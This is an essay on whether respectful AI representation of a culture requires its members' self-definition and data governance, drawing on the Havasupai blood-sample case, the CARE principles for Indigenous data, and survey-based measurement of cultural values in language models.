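# Community self-definition and data sovereignty as conditions of respectful AI representation

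## What the claim says and the argument from respect

AI systems that produce language routinely summarise a people's customs and attribute values to its members, and they sometimes write in its language or in the voice of a member. All of this counts here as *representation*. On one view, which Indigenous scholars and organisations have done much to develop, respecting a culture requires that its members define how others represent it and govern the data behind the representation. On this view, both requirements apply even when an outsider's account would be accurate.

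Suppose someone asks a chatbot what the Havasupai believe about their land. The Havasupai are a Native American people who live at the base of the Grand Canyon in Arizona and had about 650 registered members in 2010 (Havasupai Tribe and Arizona Board of Regents, 2010). The chatbot can state as fact that the Havasupai originated in the canyon. It can write as a member would, saying "we come from the canyon". It can attribute the belief to the Havasupai and add that geneticists trace the ancestors of Native Americans to Asia. It can also refer the user to what the tribe publishes about itself, or decline to answer. Accuracy rules out some versions of these answers, but it doesn't settle whether a machine should write "we" for the Havasupai at all. The claim is that the Havasupai have a say in that decision, and perhaps the final say.

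The claim has two parts. *Self-definition* means that members of a group decide who belongs, what matters in their culture and what terms others use to describe it. *Data governance* is the power to decide how data are collected, stored, shared, used and withdrawn. Either can exist without the other. A developer could invite Havasupai writers to draft the chatbot's answer and then keep every recording they made, for any later use. A tribe could also hold all its records on its own servers while a company continued to describe it using travel blogs. Advocates use the term *Indigenous data sovereignty* for an Indigenous people's right to govern data about itself, its lands or its knowledge, whoever holds the data. The CARE principles of 2019 turned this right into a standard.

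The claim also has a weak form, in which developers must hear the members, and a strong form, in which members may refuse and the refusal is binding. Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, borrow the "ladder of citizen participation" that Sherry Arnstein drew up for public planning in 1969. Its middle rungs are informing, consultation and placation, which Arnstein counted as tokenism, and its top rungs include partnership and citizen control. Mushkani and colleagues place ordinary AI practice at informing or consultation at best. A developer can satisfy the weak form on the middle rungs by listening carefully and then doing what it had already planned. Even the top rungs don't quite capture the strong form, because control over a system that is going to exist is different from the power to stay out of it.

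Other reasons for letting a culture's members shape its portrayal are more familiar but apply in fewer cases. Members usually know their culture better than outsiders do, but that reason lapses once an outsider gets it right. Companies want products that sell, but the 650 Havasupai are too small a market to give them a reason to consult the tribe. Democratic reasons are closer to the argument from respect. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) separates instrumental reasons (letting affected people decide produces better results) from non-instrumental ones (it prevents illegitimate authority or coercion). Yet in a fair vote among everyone a chatbot affects, the Havasupai would have 650 votes among many millions. A *respect-based reason* rests on what others owe the culture's members, so it still holds when an outsider's portrayal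 is accurate, the market is small or the members are outvoted.

### Four premises

The argument from respect can be put like this:

1. To respect people is to treat them as authorities on who they are.
2. An AI system's portrayal of a people acts as a public statement of who they are.
3. Members hold a culture in common, so the authority over it belongs to them collectively.
4. Authority over a portrayal is empty without control of the data behind it.

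If all four premises hold, a developer who portrays a people without their agreement, using data they don't control, fails to respect them even when every sentence of the portrayal is true. The premises come from different writers and are not equally strong.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on respect includes, among its standing questions, how respect differs from esteem, honour and toleration. In 1977 the philosopher Stephen Darwall gave the now standard answer, which distinguishes two kinds of respect. *Recognition respect* is a disposition to give some fact about a thing its proper weight when deciding how to act, and everyone can claim it equally, simply as a person. *Appraisal respect* is esteem for someone's character or achievements, and people deserve more or less of it. The argument depends on recognition respect from the people who build and deploy the system. A chatbot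 can imitate appraisal respect by praising a tribe's ancient wisdom, even if its developers gave no weight to what the tribe would want.

Recognition respect gives people authority over their own commitments, meanings and terms, but not over every fact about themselves, so the premise holds only in a narrower form. A man can be wrong about his blood pressure, his temper or where his great-grandparents were born, and it isn't disrespectful to believe a doctor or a parish register instead. But overruling him about what he is committed to, which ties he lives by or what name he answers to treats him as an object of study.

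The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor explains why this should matter so much. In his 1992 essay on the politics of recognition, he argued that people's identities form partly through the recognition others give them, and that a demeaning picture can injure those who come to see themselves in it. Fichte had earlier held, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on recognition, that we become conscious of our own autonomy only when another subject "summons" us. But Taylor's account doesn't fully support the argument from respect, because he objects only to distortion, and an accurate outsider doesn't distort. He also denied that a culture has a right to a favourable judgement of its worth, and allowed only that study should begin by presuming it has worth.

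It is less obvious that a chatbot's answer is a public statement, since only one person reads it. But the same model gives similar answers to everyone who asks, and most people who ask about a tribe of 650 will never meet a member who could correct them. Someone can also end up speaking for a group without being appointed. In *Speaking for Others*, Salkin describes "audience conferral", in which someone becomes a group's informal representative when and because an audience treats them as one. *Philosopher Wendy Salkin tackles the ethics of speaking for others*, from Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences, gives the example of the only Black person in a room, whom the rest treat as speaking for all Black people. Townsend and Lupin add that audiences sometimes pick spokespersons whom neither the group nor the supposed spokespersons accept, and keep doing so despite protests.

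These writers are writing about people, so applying the idea to software is an extension. The extension seems fair when a model writes in the voice of a community member, and it suggests that a disclaimer under the answer won't do much good. It seems strained when a model summarises an ethnography and names the anthropologist, because the reader can then take the summary as one scholar's statement about the Havasupai.

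Alcoff (1991), in *The Problem of Speaking for Others*, asked whether it is ever valid to speak for people who are unlike oneself or less privileged. She doubted that anyone can cleanly separate speaking *about* others from speaking *for* them, which supports the argument, but she didn't conclude that outsiders should keep quiet. One of her opening examples is a lecturer who announced that as a white man he did not feel qualified to speak for feminist and postcolonial perspectives, and then gave a talk on architecture instead. The audience, which included many white women and members of oppressed national minorities, was disappointed. A chatbot that declines every question about a small people would leave its users similarly disappointed. Alcoff's remedy was for speakers to examine their own position, answer for what they say and look at its effects. This supports the weak form of the claim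 without giving anyone a veto.

Sharing a culture does not by itself give a group authority over it. No single Havasupai can license the tribe's origin story on behalf of everyone, since no single member owns it, but it doesn't follow that all of them together can. Speakers of English share English too, and nobody has authority over it. For Indigenous peoples, the basis for collective authority is political standing. They have governments, and in 2007 the United Nations affirmed their right to "maintain, control, protect, and develop their cultural heritage". *Navigating University Openness in Research Policy Inconsistent with Indigenous Data Sovereignty* presents this wording alongside the history of tribal sovereignty in the United States. Scott Richard Lyons, a scholar of Native American writing, extended sovereignty to speech in 2000. His term *rhetorical sovereignty* means the inherent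 right and ability of peoples to determine "their own communicative needs and desires". This right belongs to a people, whereas Darwall's respect is owed to individual persons. The premise is therefore strong for groups with institutions that can give or refuse permission, and weak for loose identities such as "the young" or "Southerners". Even a people with institutions may disagree about who speaks for it, as the Tasmanian dispute over the language palawa kani shows.

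In *Indigenous Futures in Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Cardona-Rivera, Alladin and colleagues apply Lyons's idea to language models and describe a "paradox of participation". A people that wants generative AI to represent it has to supply data about its values and ways of knowing, and then loses the power to govern that data. If it withholds the data, models represent it using what outsiders have already written. This paradox is the best support for the premise about data, though "empty" is an overstatement. A tribe can publish its own account, correct a false one or embarrass a company without controlling any data, but it can't enforce a refusal. Only the strong form of the claim requires data governance.

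### The Havasupai blood samples

A dispute over blood samples from the Havasupai tribe tested most of these premises. In 1989 a member of the tribe asked John Martin, an anthropologist at Arizona State University (ASU), to look into an apparent epidemic of diabetes. Martin, who had worked with the Havasupai since 1963, brought in a geneticist, Therese Markow, who also wanted to study schizophrenia. He told her that the Havasupai would probably not be interested, though he didn't rule it out, and almost immediately she prepared a grant application for schizophrenia research among them. This account comes from the Arizona Court of Appeals' decision in *Havasupai Tribe v. Arizona Board of Regents* (2008). The judges took most of the facts from an investigator's report and, as procedure required at that stage, read them in the plaintiffs' favour.

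According to the court, the researchers drew blood from more than 200 Havasupai between 1990 and 1992, and in exchange ASU let 15 tribal members attend some summer courses free. Markow reported in November 1991 that tribal members varied too little genetically to explain who got the disease. Researchers at ASU and elsewhere kept using the samples.

More than a hundred donors signed a form that gave the purpose as "to study the causes of behavioral/medical disorders". In the Arizona Board of Regents' *Joint Answering Brief* (2008), the defendants cited Markow's testimony that donors heard a script naming diabetes, schizophrenia and depression. But Drabiak-Syed (2010), in *Lessons from Havasupai Tribe v. Arizona State University Board of Regents*, reports that Martin repeatedly told the Tribal Council that diabetes was the sole purpose. She adds that from 1991 to 1994 a researcher named Daniel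 Benyshek took only oral consent and told donors that the study was about diabetes.

Drabiak-Syed counts 23 papers, articles and dissertations that used the blood, 15 of them about schizophrenia, inbreeding or ancient migration. The migration studies traced the tribe's ancestors to Asia. The Havasupai hold that they originated in the Grand Canyon, and according to The Independent's *Blood feud in the Grand Canyon*, their sovereignty and their claim to be the canyon's guardians are based on that origin.

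The tribe found out in March 2003, when Carletta Tilousi, a member studying at ASU, went to a doctoral student's dissertation defence and asked whether he had the donors' permission. In May the Tribal Council banished ASU's professors and employees from the reservation, finding "an invasion of the Tribe's rights to cultural privacy". The council could do no more, because the samples were in laboratories outside the reservation. In March 2004 the tribe offered to settle for $50 million on behalf of itself and its members, and a separate group of 52 members, including Tilousi, asked for $10 million.

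A federal court dismissed the claim about informed consent because, Drabiak-Syed explains, the donors knew the nature of the physical contact. They had agreed to a blood draw, and even a lie about its purpose would not undo that consent. The court also dismissed the claims that the tribe had brought as *parens patriae*, a government suing on behalf of its people. Back in state court, a judge dismissed the remaining claims because the claimants' letters lacked facts to support the sums they demanded. On 28 November 2008 the Court of Appeals reversed that decision by two votes to one. Its ruling concerned whether the letters were adequate, and the case never reached a trial on whether the researchers had wronged anyone.

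The parties settled in March 2010, and a committee of the Arizona legislature approved the agreement on 20 April. The university side undertook to:

- pay $700,000, which went to 41 individual plaintiffs
- return all the blood samples in its possession
- return the documents containing research derived from them
- end its ethics approvals for any research using the samples
- list every institution to which it had sent them.

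The joint statement by the Havasupai Tribe and Arizona Board of Regents also announced a formal apology, scholarships, and a joint search for money to build a clinic and a high school. The bioethicists Caplan and Moreno (2010) pointed out in *The Havasu ‘Baaja tribe and informed consent* that the settlement acknowledged no liability. Markow has denied wrongdoing throughout. In 2013 the science writer Ricki Lewis argued that the alleged wrongs "never happened". The Center for Genetics and Society replied in *Havasupai, HeLa, and the Fallacy of Neutral Science* that Lewis did not appear to have spoken to any Havasupai.

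### Whether individual consent explains the wrong

A sceptic can account for nearly all of this without any group right. People gave blood for one purpose and researchers used it for another, so each donor has a complaint. Much of Drabiak-Syed's own legal argument also relies on the limits of individual consent. She reasons that if I let you open one of my letters, I haven't let you open the rest or pass the first one around. This explanation is simpler because nobody has to say what a group right is or who exercises it.

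The consent form is a problem for the sceptic. Stanford Law School's *The Havasupai Case and How to Make Consent Forms Better* concedes that the wording would permit the additional studies. If a signature settles the matter, the donors who signed have no case. The sceptic can answer that what people understood matters more than what they signed. As the lawyer Henry Greely said in Stanford Law School's *DNA Returned To Tribe, Raising Questions About Consent*, "consent is not a form, it's a process". Mello and Wolf (2010), in *The Havasupai Indian Tribe Case*, thought that the settlement left the question of consent open for genetic research.

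The wrong to people who never gave blood is harder to explain in terms of individual consent. Donors made up perhaps a third of the tribe, yet the migration papers were about the Havasupai as a people. Even if every donor had knowingly agreed to ancestry research, some 400 other people would still have found a university using their relatives' blood to contradict the story on which their claim to the canyon rests. *Secondary uses and the governance of de-identified data* makes the related point that removing personal names doesn't prevent harm to a group if the collection keeps the group's name. A language model's portrait of a people likewise names the group, even if it doesn't identify anyone whose words went into it.

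A sceptic can reasonably reply that having an interest in what relatives disclose does not give anyone a veto over it. My cousin can publish an ancestry test result without asking me, although it reveals something about me too. The Havasupai case differs because the tribe had acted as a body. The Tribal Council authorised the diabetes project in May 1990, and *Indigenous Peoples’ human genomic sovereignty* treats studies that the council had not authorised as the main point of contention. The university therefore had an agreement with a government as well as with the donors, and the first could be broken even if every donor's consent was honoured. This shows a collective wrong in addition to the individual ones. It does not establish a collective right over all research about the group, because breaking a promise is wrong whatever one thinks about culture.

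The parties disagreed about what the tribe had lost. The defendants told the appeals court that the tribe was complaining of a lost chance to negotiate compensation. In the *Tilousi opening brief* (2008), the individual plaintiffs said that ASU had gone beyond the scope of the project and, in doing so, had violated their religious and spiritual beliefs. Consent explains why exceeding the scope was wrong, but explaining the injury to belief takes something like the argument from respect. The settlement was mixed, with money going to individuals and the blood returning to the tribe.

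Commentators drew opposite lessons for data governance. Caplan and Moreno proposed treating tissue as a gift, so that donors give up all control when they hand it over and researchers need not come back for permission. A Canadian geneticist who works with aboriginal communities had suggested in 2006 that people lend their DNA for a particular study and take it back afterwards. Treating tissue as a gift would end disputes of this kind because researchers would no longer make a promise they could break, but a people could then refuse only at the start, before anyone knows what the later uses will be. The Havasupai case has already led some tribes to turn researchers away altogether, which is a serious loss for peoples with high rates of disease.

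### Whether an accurate portrayal is respectful enough

A blunter objection is that a people can fairly ask outsiders only to be accurate, because anything more would give the group power over what others may say, including things that are true. The Havasupai case gives this objection real support. An archaeologist who argues from stone tools that the first Americans came from Asia has used nobody's blood and broken no promise. It is hard to see what she owes the tribe beyond care and courtesy. A right to stop her would be a right over history, but the authority that respect confers covers commitments, meanings and terms, so she is free to publish.

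The Havasupai's complaint about the use of their blood would have been just as strong if the migration papers had been flawless. Some acts are also wrong however well they match the facts. A lawyer who pleads guilty for a client without asking has wronged him, even if the client would have pleaded guilty anyway. A model's output that says "we believe" on behalf of the Havasupai has the same defect, even if they do hold that belief. Accuracy also doesn't determine which facts to include, and deciding what matters about a people is a large part of self-definition. A chatbot could answer "Who are the Havasupai?" with true sentences about diabetes, inbreeding and a lawsuit, and produce a portrait that few Havasupai would choose.

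So the objection holds for only one kind of answer. A chatbot doesn't need permission to report the Havasupai account of their origin in the canyon alongside the genetic evidence if it makes clear whose account each one is, though its developers would do well to ask members what its answer leaves out. Permission is a reasonable demand when the system speaks in the people's voice, repeats knowledge that members shared in confidence, or draws on recordings they made for another purpose. Read this way, the strong form lets a people refuse the use of its voice and data, but not refuse to be described.

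### Five questions

A developer that says it "consulted the community" could mean almost anything. Five questions help clarify what the consultation involved, and the answers can differ within a single project, as they did with the blood samples.

- **Who defines the group?** The tribe did, through its own register of members.
- **Who chose the questions and categories?** A Havasupai woman raised diabetes. Researchers chose schizophrenia, inbreeding and migration.
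- **Who agreed to each use?** The Tribal Council and the donors agreed to diabetes research. For the rest, Markow relied on the wording of a form and a script.
- **Who controls the data?** ASU did until 2010, along with the other institutions that received samples.
- **Who can correct or withdraw the result?** The tribe got its blood back after seven years. The papers were already in print.

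## The CARE principles for Indigenous data

If authority over a portrayal requires control of the data behind it, we need to know what that control involves. The best-known attempt to define it is CARE, which stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics.

The CARE principles began at a workshop on Indigenous data sovereignty, which Stephanie Russo Carroll of the University of Arizona and Maui Hudson of the University of Waikato ran on 8 November 2018 during International Data Week in Gaborone, Botswana. Carroll, Garba and colleagues (2020), in *The CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance*, describe how the organisers compared nine existing frameworks, six from Indigenous bodies and three from the mainstream. The participants decided that the mainstream frameworks already dealt well enough with data as objects, so they concentrated on the people whom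 data concern and the purposes data serve. They agreed on four headings, split into small groups to write the detail, and sent the draft to Indigenous leaders and scholars for comment. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the finished text, *CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance*, in September 2019. It has four principles, each with three sub-principles.

### How FAIR data can breach CARE

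The drafters designed CARE to complement FAIR, a set of rules that scientists published in 2016 to make research data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. In practice, this means giving a dataset a permanent identifier, describing it in standard terms, storing it in a format that other software can read, and stating the conditions for using it. FAIR data need not be open. *Data Findability, Governance, and Community Engagement for Māori Research Data Sovereignty* (Brown, West and colleagues, 2026) points out that the rules only call for clear conditions of access. An archive that restricts access can comply if its catalogue explains how to apply.

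The dispute between FAIR and CARE is less about openness than about who sets the conditions of access, which FAIR doesn't specify. Suppose Arizona State University had put genetic data from the Havasupai blood samples into a repository, with an identifier, full documentation and a committee of geneticists to vet applications. The dataset could be fully FAIR even if the committee approved another study of the tribe's migration from Asia without telling any Havasupai, which would breach CARE. Carroll, Herczog and colleagues (2021), in *Operationalizing the CARE and FAIR Principles for Indigenous data futures*, note that a researcher working alone can usually check a dataset against FAIR as a technical exercise, whereas CARE requires engagement with people.

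Data can also satisfy CARE but fall short of FAIR. Many tribal databases follow the tribe's own protocols but lack the metadata that FAIR calls for. Missing metadata also weakens a people's control, because they can't govern data that nobody can find. Brown and colleagues report that New Zealand's universities have no internal way to track the Māori research data they hold, which leaves both the universities and Māori unable to govern it.

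### The four principles

Under CARE, "Indigenous data" covers more than a people's own records about itself. Carroll and colleagues include information about lands and resources, records about individuals such as census and health data, and a people's collective knowledge, such as stories and oral histories. A government or university may hold any of these.

| Sub-principle | What it demands | Who must act |
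|---|---|---|
| C1: inclusive development and innovation | Support Indigenous nations and communities in using and reusing data for their own development | Governments and institutions |
| C2: governance and citizen engagement | Nothing directly; it describes how data help communities plan services and scrutinise policies | Nobody |
| C3: equitable outcomes | Let communities benefit fairly from any value the data create | Implied: whoever gains from the data |
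| A1: rights and interests | Respect collective and individual rights to free, prior and informed consent, for collection and for use | Implied: whoever collects or uses the data |
| A2: data for governance | Give Indigenous nations access to data that support self-government | Implied: whoever holds the data |
| A3: governance of data | Accept the people's own protocols and its leadership over stewardship and access | Implied: whoever holds the data |
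| R1: positive relationships | Build respect, reciprocity and trust as the people defines them, and uphold its dignity | Those working with the data |
| R2: capability and capacity | Improve data literacy and support an Indigenous data workforce and infrastructure | Implied: whoever uses the data |
| R3: languages and worldviews | Provide resources for data grounded in the people's language, values and experience | Not stated |
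| E1: harm and benefit | Avoid data that stigmatise a people or portray it in terms of deficit; judge harms and benefits from its perspective | Not stated |
| E2: justice | Address imbalances of power and resources; include community representatives in ethical processes | Not stated |
| E3: future use | Plan for later uses and harms by the community's values; record origin, purpose and limits on reuse | Not stated |

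The rights belong to Indigenous peoples and nations. Carroll and colleagues distinguish these peoples and nations from other Indigenous groups, such as charities and businesses, which may have a stake in a decision but have no inherent sovereignty. On that view, a company can't satisfy A1 by consulting its own Indigenous employees.

E1 is harder to interpret. A table of diabetes rates portrays a people by what is wrong with its health, yet a Havasupai woman asked for research on diabetes. The sensible reading is that E1 concerns framing and purpose, and that a people may well want unflattering data about itself. The wording about deficit doesn't quite make this explicit, but the rule that the people's own perspective decides what counts as harm supports this reading.

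### Article 31 and its legal force

The CARE principles are based on the United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, above all on Article 31. Under this article, Indigenous peoples have the right to control their cultural heritage, traditional knowledge, oral traditions, literatures, and human and genetic resources, and the right to intellectual property over them.

Article 31 doesn't mention data, but CARE's preamble connects it to data by treating the heritage embedded in a people's languages, knowledge and territories as Indigenous data. The UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples' *Right of Indigenous Peoples to data* (2025) similarly finds a right to access and control data "implied" in Article 31 and several other articles. The inference is easy for recorded stories, since a people could hardly control an oral tradition if outsiders could use the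 recordings however they liked. It is weaker for supermarket loyalty records, which the Expert Mechanism also mentions, though the Mechanism concedes that the same expectations can't apply to every kind of data.

The 143 states that voted for the Declaration in 2007 gave it political weight, but it does not bind them as a ratified treaty would. Article 31 places a duty on states to take effective measures together with Indigenous peoples, but places none directly on AI companies. Governments can commit themselves further, as Canada did in 2016 when it endorsed the Declaration without qualification and promised to implement it fully (Department of Justice Canada, 2020). Elsewhere, a people whose stories a company had used without consent could cite Article 31 in negotiations but would probably need a domestic statute or a contract to win in court.

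Later UN texts have extended the recommendations without making them binding. In the final version of its study, which went to the UN Human Rights Council in August 2025, the Expert Mechanism called on states, companies and civil society to implement CARE. It also said that museums, archives and universities should return Indigenous data they had acquired earlier. A UN draft resolution took note of the study and encouraged states to consider implementing its advice.

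### Local standards before CARE

Most of the world's more than 5,000 Indigenous cultures had no one at the meeting in Gaborone. An outsider who applied CARE but ignored a people's own rules would override that people's self-definition in the name of protecting it. *CARE Directs Us Home*, a July 2025 communiqué from the Global Indigenous Data Alliance, gives priority to local standards, so users should follow a people's own data rules where they exist. CARE is the minimum standard for all Indigenous data, and peoples without their own rules can use it as a framework for writing them.

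The communiqué lists local standards such as the Karuk Tribe's policy for research collaborations, the Sámi Ownership and Data Access principles, and OCAP, the First Nations standard that predates CARE and helped shape it. The alliance includes them because they make developers accountable to specific rights-holders. A developer that follows the Karuk policy has to deal with the Karuk Tribe, while one that applies only CARE can persuade itself that it has been respectful.

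### A dataset of recorded stories

As a hypothetical example of CARE in practice, a people of 3,000 has an elected council, an endangered language and no data standard of its own. A company wants to build an app that retells the people's stories aloud and answers children's questions about them. It plans to record 40 elders and add tapes that a linguist made in the 1970s and left to a university archive. CARE's 2019 text doesn't mention machine learning, so anyone applying it has to interpret its general wording for each stage of the project.

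Before recording, the company needs consent from the council and from each elder, and the people as a whole has a right to help write the rules for collection (A1). This most naturally means that either the council or an elder can refuse, so the council could stop an elder from contributing a story she considers her own. CARE doesn't resolve that conflict. The company should also train members to make the recordings and manage the files (R2). CARE also covers the old tapes, because the Global Indigenous Data Alliance applies it to existing collections as well as new ones.

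CARE comes closest to governing representation when data are labelled. An outside annotator might label as "myth" an account of a river's origins that a people regards as history, and a model trained on that label could learn to present the story as a myth. Authority to control lets the people determine how data represent them, so members should choose the categories. E1 also rules out labels such as "primitive belief". Some stories may belong to one family or be told only in one season. Communities can record such conditions with Traditional Knowledge Labels, which are digital tags in an archive's catalogue. According to Carroll and colleagues, the Library of Congress already uses them.

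Training is a new use, so it needs fresh consent even if the people who spoke to the linguist had agreed to an archive. Many of them will have died, and CARE has no rule about who consents for the dead and no explicit right of withdrawal. Before anyone agrees, the company ought to explain that deleting a tape later does not by itself remove what a model has learned from it. A people can also decide on some uses in advance. *Bridging Psychometric and Content Development Practices with AI* (2025) describes work on Hawaiian-language assessments under a policy that keeps assessment data under community control and bars commercial or external research use.

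An engineer would normally test the app by counting the words it gets wrong. Under E1 and E2, members also have to judge the harms and benefits, so they need to hear the retellings before children do. They might reject a retelling in which every word is correct because it gives away an ending that a listener should work out, or because it makes an ancestor look foolish.

When the company releases the app, C3 entitles the people to a fair share of the value, perhaps as royalties or free use in their schools. A2 supports their claim to copies of the recordings and transcripts. The general principle of responsibility requires the company to publish evidence of how its use of the data has supported the people's self-determination and collective benefit.

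If another firm later wants the recordings for a voice-cloning product, it has to go back to the people for consent. The metadata should state where the recordings came from and what limits apply (E3), and Carroll and colleagues want the need for new consent recorded in machine-readable form so that software can flag it. Requiring new consent is the opposite of Caplan and Moreno's proposal to treat donated tissue as a gift. The requirement works only if later users check the metadata and act on it. *IKTRACE* (2026), a paper on Indigenous knowledge in academic writing, reports that the Algonquian Dictionaries Project once had to demand the deletion of improperly extracted data from AI repositories. The Asia Indigenous Peoples Caucus complains in *EMRIP19* (2026) that others are already scraping languages and oral histories without consent.

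### From data to what a model produces

CARE has a lot of bearing on the story app because the app depends on the people's recordings, but much less on a general chatbot that answers a question about the same people from travel blogs. CARE recognises authority over how peoples are "represented and identified within data", and E1 likewise concerns portrayals in data. Neither provision covers the sentences that a finished model generates. Even a model that learned from perfectly governed recordings could invent a ceremony. Good data governance can make inaccurate or harmful representations less likely but can't rule them out, although *IKTRACE* presents adherence to CARE as a way of ensuring that computational methods don't generate them.

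Applying the CARE principles to a system's outputs requires an extra premise, that whoever has authority over data about a people also has authority over what the system generates about them. A modest defence treats an output as one more use of the data behind it. On this view, if the council licensed the recordings for retelling stories, it could object when the app starts giving political opinions in an elder's voice. The defence works when a developer has taken identifiable material from a people. It is much weaker for a chatbot trained on a few sentences about the people among billions of others, because nobody can easily show which sentences produced a given answer.

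A bolder defence widens the definition of data. The UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples defines Indigenous data as any information, in any format, that is about or from Indigenous peoples or may affect them. The May 2025 draft of its study also proposed extending Indigenous sovereignty to algorithmic models and AI systems. On this definition, the chatbot's answer is Indigenous data, and CARE applies to it in full. But a newspaper report on a tribal election and an archaeologist's book on migration are then Indigenous data too. If authority to control covered those, a people could stop others from publishing true statements about it, and the argument from respect doesn't support that power.

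The modest version is better. It covers roughly the cases where requiring permission already seemed reasonable, when a system uses a people's voice, confidences or recordings. For ordinary descriptions, the UN Declaration offers more than CARE. Article 15 gives Indigenous peoples a right to have the dignity and diversity of their cultures "appropriately reflected in education and public information", which could well include a chatbot's answers. Article 13 covers their right to choose and keep their own names for communities, places and persons. A portrayal can be appropriate without the people's approval, so Article 15 is a reason to consult members and correct errors, but it does not give the people a veto.

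### Whether anyone can audit or enforce CARE

Even for data, a common worry is that CARE is too general to check. Rezende, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Modelo de Maturidade de Dados Científicos de Pesquisa baseado nos Princípios CARE*, support the principles but write that they tend to be discussed rather than applied, because institutions struggle to put them into practice. The wording supports this worry, since only C1 and R1 explicitly state who must act, and two auditors could easily disagree about whether a 5% royalty on the story app was equitable.

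Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2021 that no process existed for assessing whether a research project met the CARE principles. They noted that FAIR had taken eight years, from 2012 to 2020, to go from first idea to agreed assessment criteria, and thought CARE might get there by 2022 if everything went efficiently. The work was still under way in 2025. SciDataCon's *The CARE Data Maturity model in practice* (2025) announced a conference session that October at which the team would present its progress on the model and seek feedback on the criteria and indicators.

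Rezende and colleagues found that several of the model's indicators offer guidance but don't specify how to measure levels of compliance. Their own version scores each indicator 0 if it is absent, 1 if it is under development and 2 if it is fully in place. It also adds the option to review or withdraw consent, which CARE's text leaves out. They haven't yet validated it in real institutions, and a score of 2 for a consent procedure wouldn't show that the people felt free to refuse.

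The 2025 communiqué suggests a stronger reply to the charge of vagueness, that CARE is general on purpose. A single measurable procedure for consent would impose the same institution on thousands of peoples, so the detail has to come from local standards. This reply works where a people has written such a standard, but it doesn't help much elsewhere, because a people without one has to rely on CARE and the unfinished tools around it.

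Progress on provenance is more concrete. In November 2025 the engineers' association IEEE published *Recommended Practice for Provenance of Indigenous Peoples' Data*, a standard for recording how data relate to Indigenous peoples, from a working group that Carroll chaired. Auditors can use it to check whether a training set records which people the material concerns. Baker (2025) reports in *U of A expert leads process to codify the first global standard* that the standard counts machines and applications among "data actors" but makes the humans in charge responsible for them. A provenance record can help to expose a breach, but it can't show whether anyone consented freely.

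Nothing in the CARE principles compels a developer to comply. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) lists CARE among community regimes for data and compares these regimes with the conditions Elinor Ostrom identified for lasting self-government of shared resources. Those conditions include monitors who are accountable to the resource's users, and sanctions that increase with the seriousness of the offence. CARE has no sanctions, and its nearest equivalent to monitoring is the duty to publish evidence of benefit, which leaves developers to report on themselves.

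Baker quotes Carroll's answer that, where law and institutional policy are missing, a standard gives Indigenous nations something to point to and a basis for later policy. Some evidence supports this. According to SciDataCon, CARE has informed Australia's code of ethics for Indigenous research and UNESCO's recommendation on open science. Imperial College London's *Introducing the CARE Principles* says that research staff and students who handle Indigenous data should follow CARE. But these are mostly rules for researchers, and a company that hasn't signed up to them risks little more than embarrassment. CARE gets its force from those who can withhold what a developer wants: a funder, a legislature, a people that keeps possession of its data as OCAP provides, or an organisation that releases data only under terms such as New Zealand's Kaitiakitanga License.

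## Measuring a culture's values by survey

A people that keeps its own recordings can make a developer negotiate for them. It has much less leverage over a developer that only wants to know what its members value, because social scientists have surveyed people about their values for decades and anyone can download the answers. Surveys like these are *external measurement*, meaning that people outside the group chose the questions, categories and samples used to find its values.

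The usual source is the World Values Survey (WVS), which the political scientist Ronald Inglehart founded in 1981. Its waves have reached more than 120 countries that together hold almost 90% of the world's population, according to the University of Michigan's *World Values Survey (WVS)*. Interviewers ask about religion, family, work, politics and trust, and most questions come with a fixed set of answers. One question is whether employers should favour citizens over immigrants when jobs are scarce.

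### From questionnaire to target

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic set out an influential version of the method in 2023. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, built a dataset called GlobalOpinionQA from 353 WVS questions and 2,203 from the Pew Research Center's surveys of global attitudes. They then worked in four steps:

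1. Pick multiple-choice questions that people in several countries have answered.
2. For each country, calculate the share of respondents who chose each option.
3. Put the same question to the model and record the probability it assigns to each option.
4. Score how closely the two sets of shares match, and average the scores over all the questions.

The score for a question is one minus the *Jensen-Shannon distance*. To calculate it, take the model's shares $p$ and the country's shares $q$, and find the point $m$ halfway between them. Then measure how far each lies from the halfway point:

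$$\text{score} = 1 - \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i \log_2 \frac{p_i}{m_i} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i \log_2 \frac{q_i}{m_i}}$$

With base-2 logarithms, the score is 1 when the shares are identical and 0 when the model and the country's respondents never choose the same option.

The model that Durmus and colleagues tested, now of historical interest only, gave answers closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Asking the questions in Russian, Chinese or Turkish didn't change that. Asking how someone from a particular country would respond moved the answers towards that country's, but sometimes the answers reflected stereotypes. When the researchers asked how a Russian would judge sex between unmarried adults, the model gave a 73.9% probability to "morally unacceptable", which about 31% of Russians chose, and 0.5% to "morally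 acceptable", which 42.1% chose.

Durmus and colleagues presented the score as a way to detect over- and under-representation, and declined to say how closely a model ought to match any country. They also conceded that averaging answers within a country hides disagreement there, which matters a great deal for a small people.

### A people of three per cent

Suppose a question has three options, and a country consists of a majority (97%) and a small people (3%) who answer very differently.

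| | Option A | Option B | Option C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Small people | 10% | 20% | 70% |
| Whole country | 58.5% | 29.7% | 11.8% |

A model that copies the majority splits its answers 60/30/10. For the whole country, the sum under the square root is about 0.0006, so the distance is 0.025 and the score is 0.98. For the smaller group, the midpoint between its answers and the model's is 35/25/40. The two sums in the formula are 0.345 and 0.320, and their average is 0.333. The distance is the square root of that average, 0.577, so the score is 0.42.

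A developer who looks only at country scores will see 0.98 and look no further. Even if the developer trained the model until it reproduced the country's shares exactly, the country score would reach 1.00 and the small people's score would rise only to 0.44.

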